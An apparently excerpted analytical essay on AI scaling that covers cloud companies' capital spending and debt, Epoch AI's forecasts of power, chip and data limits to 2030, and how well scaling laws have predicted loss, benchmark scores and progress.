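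Cash is a nearer limit for the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while the cash from their operations grew 23% a year. On these trends, spending overtakes operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group have to run down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Amazon has already passed that point. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. All five companies remained profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

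### Borrowing and the fall in share prices

The Bank of England warned in November that the scale and breadth of AI financing had made the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, although the boom was supporting economic growth. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

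Bonds are only part of what these companies owe or might owe. The Bank of England put their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of this will fall due over many years, and some guarantees may never have to be paid, but the total is more than five times what the four biggest spenders planned to invest in 2026.

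Investors were already nervous. In late October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its value, or $500 billion, in the worst trading day in its history, and Amazon lost about 7%, according to Chittum. Both had missed analysts' forecasts for earnings and revenue.

Falling share prices are poor evidence that demand for compute is weakening. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but Chittum reports that investors were worried about slower growth in its search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its cloud business grew 48%, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, just as some of these companies need outside money.

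Analysts already expect investment to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their average forecast rising from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little confidence, because even the four companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July. If the analysts are right, though, investment will stop growing by about 2028.

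### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The best-known study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024. It examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's about 10,000 times over. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each limit would allow:

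| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit is too far off to matter this decade. It exists because each update to a model's weights has to finish before the next can start, and adding chips shortens an update only up to a point.

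Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first input to run short. It calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, or 200 times the power used to train Meta's largest model in 2024. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, and some outside forecasts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Both companies divide their power between many sites and uses, so neither could put it all into one run. Still, developers have found power at least as fast as Epoch AI's study required. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

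Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. The study estimated that by 2030, building and running the power supply would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Delays are a bigger problem than cost, since a new transmission line takes about ten years and the average wait to connect a new power station to the US grid had reached five years.

**Chips.** The planned run would need almost 20 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) or their equivalent in newer chips. If one developer can get a fifth of the supply, the total supply must reach 100 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. With sales of new computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, the total passes 100 million during 2027, three years before they are needed. The study identified advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the fast memory itself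 as the bottlenecks, and Epoch AI later found that both had limited production in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the 2022 scaling law, this would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But many current models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that such models might need 240 tokens per parameter. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl, a standard archive of web pages. At this ratio, the indexed web would support a run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

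Developers can raise this limit by training on the same text more than once, apparently up to about five times with little loss. Since the best model size grows in proportion to the amount of text, five times as many tokens support 25 times the compute, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Images, video and AI-written text would raise the limit further. But much of the web is of low quality, so text could become scarce sooner than the study's central estimate implies, though probably not for training runs of the size developers have made so far.

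The supply of power and chips has so far matched or exceeded the forecast, but it is unclear whether training runs have. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run as of mid-2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold each year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2030, the trend passes through 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, when Grok 4 appeared, and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. Grok 4 therefore used about five times as much compute as the trend implied at its release, but unless there is a larger run, the record will be below the trend by the end of 2026. Companies publish few such figures, so a larger run may already have taken place.

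If there has been none, the reason is more likely to be choice than shortage. Anthropic stayed at the frontier with smaller runs, and developers have been using compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers' requests instead. The study forecast what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do. In the study's 2025 successor, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considered growth to 2030 feasible and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

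### Building time

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of the returns will expand perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting after each step to see how the new models sell. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

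The slowdown had not appeared a year later. The 2025 forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but its president later testified that the company would triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion. xAI had already shown that a determined company can build faster, by finishing its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument is still hard to test, because the longest delays apply to investments larger than any developer has made. There are small signs of strain, such as Microsoft cutting $5 billion from its 2026 plans because suppliers delivered capacity late.

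### How much progress would slow

If returns to effective compute are logarithmic, capability rises by *b*(*g* + *h*) a year, where *g* is the growth rate of compute and *h* that of algorithmic efficiency, so progress slows when either rate falls. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide, *g* would fall from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 1.4 (0.34).

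With no efficiency gains, progress falls to 0.34/1.39, or 24% of its former pace. If efficiency still triples every year, *h* stays at 1.10 and progress falls to 1.44/2.48, or 58%. The table also gives an intermediate case, in which longer runs and larger shares run out but investment keeps growing:

| Yearly growth in compute | Pace with no efficiency gains | Pace if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
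| 4× | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5× | 66% | 81% |
| 1.4× | 24% | 58% |

The 58% is probably too high, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If efficiency gains slow in the same proportion as compute, the pace falls to 24% again. If they slow by half, it falls to 36%.

### Time horizons with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens in the pessimistic case. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective training compute. For algorithmic efficiency *A*, they use an idea production function like the one for computer chips, but with the compute for experiments, *E*, in place of researchers:

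growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

Here β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. For efficiency *A* to grow steadily, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute *E*. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, both sources of progress depend on that rate, and halving it halves the growth rate of time horizons.

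The relation also requires horizons to follow a power law in compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope fitted the data well over about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and consider the test suggestive rather than decisive.

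In the paper, a 1% rise in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, and λ/β is about 0.95. With these figures, if compute grows fourfold a year, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth METR had measured. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, horizons would take well over two years to double instead of seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the largest models' shortfall is real and returns are diminishing, the delays are longer, and even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of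 two.

The most contestable assumption is that compute, rather than research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption rules out a future in which AI systems that do research speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems could make a much larger difference because their number and ability could grow far faster. In its original study of time horizons, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR also expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but it expects more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

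Progress since the forecast has been faster than the model predicted. By November 2026, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, nearly twice the earlier growth rate. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to grow about 15-fold a year, and no measurement comes close. Something else must have contributed, such as a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning or help from AI systems. If it was a one-off scale-up, the old relation could return. Either way, the 2033 date now looks too late, since the best models already complete week-long tasks. The general point that slower compute growth would also slow the discovery of algorithms still seems right.

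### Cheaper chips after spending levels off

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because a constant budget still adds chips every year, each generation of chips is better than the last, and developers can train new models on the chips they already have.

If training compute grows 1.49-fold a year, a 70-fold increase, the size of the step between early GPT models, takes nearly 11 years, compared with about three at the former pace. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 70-fold in 2.8 years instead of 1.7. Users would notice the difference, but models would still improve a great deal within a decade.

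Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the rate of 1.49 is 1.36 to 1.66, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some of the rate may also depend on the boom, because AI sales pay for the research behind new chips. If Wright's law applies, prices will fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially.

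Buyers may get more from each dollar even without better chips. Google's in-house TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. More competition could therefore bring a substantial but one-time cut in prices. Peak calculating speed may also understate the improvement for agents. Epoch AI found that the capacity of newly sold chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

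## What the scaling laws make predictable

Slower growth in compute would make it more important to know in advance what each training run will achieve. Scaling laws help because the relation between compute and loss holds over many orders of magnitude. Lowering the loss takes large increases in compute, but a developer can measure the relation on small models and use it to estimate the loss a much larger run will reach.

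### From small runs to a large one

Developers can't tune a very large model by trial and error, because each attempt would cost too much. Instead, they train a series of much smaller models with the same methods, fit a curve to the losses, extend it to the planned budget, and then train the large model. In this invented example, the first three runs are real and the last two are forecasts:

| Run | Compute | Loss | Fall since the previous run |
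|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3.00 | – |
| Small | 100 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Small | 10,000 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Forecast | 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 0.15 |
| Forecast | 100,000,000 | 1.875 | 0.075 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. If this continues, further increases after the third run would lower the loss by a total of 0.30, to a floor of 1.80. The three small runs together use about 0.01% of the compute of the largest model. A developer who ignored the floor and drew a straight line through the last two small runs on a log-log chart would predict a loss of 1.61 for the largest model, which is below the floor no model could pass.

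Extending the curve magnifies small errors. If the third run had scored 2.12 instead of 2.10, the final forecast would be 1.93, so an error of 0.02 in one run would shift the forecast by 0.05. Real fits use more runs for this reason. The forecast is also useful during training, because a loss well above the curve is a sign that something has gone wrong.

The best-known success is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any early results from the run. It based the forecast on smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about half of what GPT-2 used. OpenAI measured their loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a power law with a floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*,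 the report's chart spans about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so OpenAI extended a curve measured over roughly six orders of magnitude by another four.

OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate but didn't publish the size of the error. Companies have little reason to publicise forecasts that fail, so one success doesn't show how often the method works. Still, this was a demanding test, and developers evidently trust the method. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from that model's developers, includes the remark that predictable test loss is one of the two defining characteristics of the GPT models.

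### Benchmark scores

A developer who knows that a model's loss will be 1.875 still doesn't know how well it will write programs or answer questions. OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Larger models sometimes do worse on a particular problem, so OpenAI averaged over groups of problems. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute.

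OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the group it charted and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is good evidence that some scores are predictable, though OpenAI chose a test where its smaller models already had some success.

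A broader check gave much worse results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) had a smooth relation between loss and score that a developer could extrapolate. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On one reading-comprehension test, the first collection seemed to give better scores at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the second seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Test details mattered too. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices.

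The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading developer, which can choose suitable tests and keep its methods consistent. Lourie and colleagues relied on two existing sets of experiments, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters. They also found that one trend seemed to be missing because the models' losses were too similar, and they acknowledge that better techniques might overcome some of these difficulties.

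*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their pretraining loss is the same, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. But developers keep changing their data, and better data seems to account for much of the recent gain in efficiency. Loss therefore predicts capabilities more reliably within one family of models than between generations, where forecasts would be most valuable.

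Sudden jumps are especially hard to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, scores start to improve only once loss falls below a threshold. If every small model scores 25% on a four-choice test, the score expected from guessing, there is no trend to extrapolate. A developer can estimate how much compute it will take to reach a known threshold, but can't locate an unknown threshold from small models that all fail.

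Even a smooth relation can magnify errors. Suppose a score rises from 20% to 80% as loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90. The error of 0.05 in the earlier example would then change the predicted score by about 30 percentage points.

### Scores without the intermediate step

Reinforcement learning makes loss a less useful guide because it raises scores without changing the pretraining loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example from Kaplan in which OpenAI's proposed limits on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 had the higher capability score.

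*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by relating pretraining compute directly to the scores of finished models. It uses six benchmarks and about 7,000 models, including many versions of the same underlying models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve for the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed. The curve estimates what good later training can achieve, rather than what an average model scores. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates are 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on difficult science questions.

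They then tested whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was hard mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the old curve.

The two-point error is in the share of models scoring at or below the curves, not in the predicted scores. A curve that predicted 100% for every model would be useless, but its error would also be two points, because every model would score at or below it. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises curves for being too high. Averaged over the benchmarks, their curves did only about a fifth better on this measure than a flat line that ignored compute.

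They also limited the main tests to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The results are therefore evidence that the relation lasts for a few months, but not that it extends to larger training runs. Over longer periods it can change enormously. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, it rose from 15% to 52%. (Some of this came from extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text.)

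### Useful abilities

When OpenAI published its loss record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. No one can fully verify this, but the published forecasts give little reason to doubt it. OpenAI connected a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced the results.

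The exams in the GPT-4 report illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI forecast the model's loss and programming scores, but it published no forecasts for these results:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

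One new model scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. It also did much better at calculus, but no better on the literature exam or the writing test. One could hardly have predicted all of these results from a single number such as loss.

Exam results are an imperfect guide to useful work. In Merali's experiments, the same increase in training compute saved translators about twice as much time as it saved consultants, analysts and managers. Even a perfect forecast of exam scores would have left most of that difference unexplained.

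Models with lower loss are still generally more useful. Raschka is struck by how well loss correlates with people's impressions of real-world performance, even though it measures only the prediction of text. The developers quoted in *GPT 4.5* also expect lower loss to bring more intelligence, but in ways they call intangible and "mysterious". A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a model with much lower loss will be better at many things, without knowing which ones.

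Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 has the same limitation. OpenAI will be able to check whether its models reach those losses, but he didn't name any capabilities, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. A list of tasks with a probability for each would be a much better test.

### Forecasts by date

The scaling laws predict the loss a developer will reach by using a given amount of compute in a given way. Predicting when the developer will reach it also requires a forecast of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the re-fitted 2022 law implies that excess loss falls by 36% a year. If they grow 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold instead, it falls by 24% a year. After three years, excess loss would be 64% higher in the slower case.

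Forecasts of loss by date can be wrong by years, as OpenAI's models show. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. Extending that trend from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.76 around the end of 2029, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026.

If gw's backlog explanation is right, the relation between loss and compute still held, and the loss changed pace because the inputs did. As nostalgebraist notes, trends in capability scores have also broken, for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025.

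Outsiders are at a particular disadvantage because they often don't know the inputs. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. Even with the correct scaling law, a wrong estimate of compute would lead to a wrong prediction.

### The record of past forecasts

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the scaling laws were only observations that might not hold forever, and that they measured word prediction rather than genuine comprehension. He set no deadline, so the essay is hard to score strictly, but progress did not stall. A year later, GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, an earlier version of the broad knowledge test, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5.

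Marcus was right that lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and better tool use rather than from pretraining alone. But the models still relied on deep learning, which kept improving.

People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI for a while. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Predictions that the stall would be permanent failed when loss fell steeply in 2026, and predictions that AI progress as a whole would stall had already failed by then.

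Ord's forecast from February 2026 is more careful. He expected perhaps a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. It is too early to check the forecast for 2027, but the one for 2026 looks wrong so far. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 159 in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June. That is close to the pace of 14 points a year since 2024. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled on the same kind of scale, and OpenAI's loss fell faster than before.

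METR's time horizons also grew faster, but this is weaker evidence against Ord. He had said that horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference, and a test that ignores cost would not reveal that spending.

Forecasts of continued progress have been more accurate about direction than speed. In 2025, METR's trend implied that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted horizon one to three months early. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, could complete tasks of two to three hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best models a year later would have had a horizon of seven to ten hours. The reported figure was about a working week, four to six times as long, although METR had changed its tasks in the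 meantime.

Some forecasts have also been too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at the time was about 75%.

People who extended existing trends have usually done better than people who predicted a slowdown. But the sample is small and informal, and training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year throughout. The record is good evidence that growing inputs kept producing progress, but little evidence about the critics' argument, which concerns what happens when inputs grow more slowly. The next few years should be a better test, because Epoch AI expects leading training runs to reach their maximum useful length around May 2027.

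### Predictable costs and high costs

At least for loss, predictability is a good answer to the charge that scaling is a gamble, but it doesn't show that scaling is efficient. A program that guesses a password by trying every combination of lower-case letters needs up to about 209 billion guesses for eight letters, and each additional letter multiplies that number by 26. The maximum number of guesses is perfectly predictable, but the method is still inefficient. With the phrase "poor but predictable scaling", Ord accepts the defenders' evidence that scaling is predictable while still criticizing it as inefficient.

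Predictability can still make an expensive project worth funding. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and has an even chance of producing a model worth $1.5 billion or one worth nothing. On average, the company loses $250 million. If it could first learn the outcome from $10 million of small runs, it would go ahead only in the good case and make an average profit of $240 million. The gain comes from avoiding large runs that would fail, since a large run still needs as much compute as before.

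Small runs also let developers compare methods using little compute, which improves efficiency. These comparisons work less well for methods whose advantage appears mainly at large scale, such as the transformer.

The calculation assumes that small training runs can predict the finished model's value, but they predict its loss most reliably. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4 but still disappointed OpenAI. A forecast of loss removes an investor's risk that training won't improve the model's predictions, but not the risk that customers won't pay enough for the improvement.
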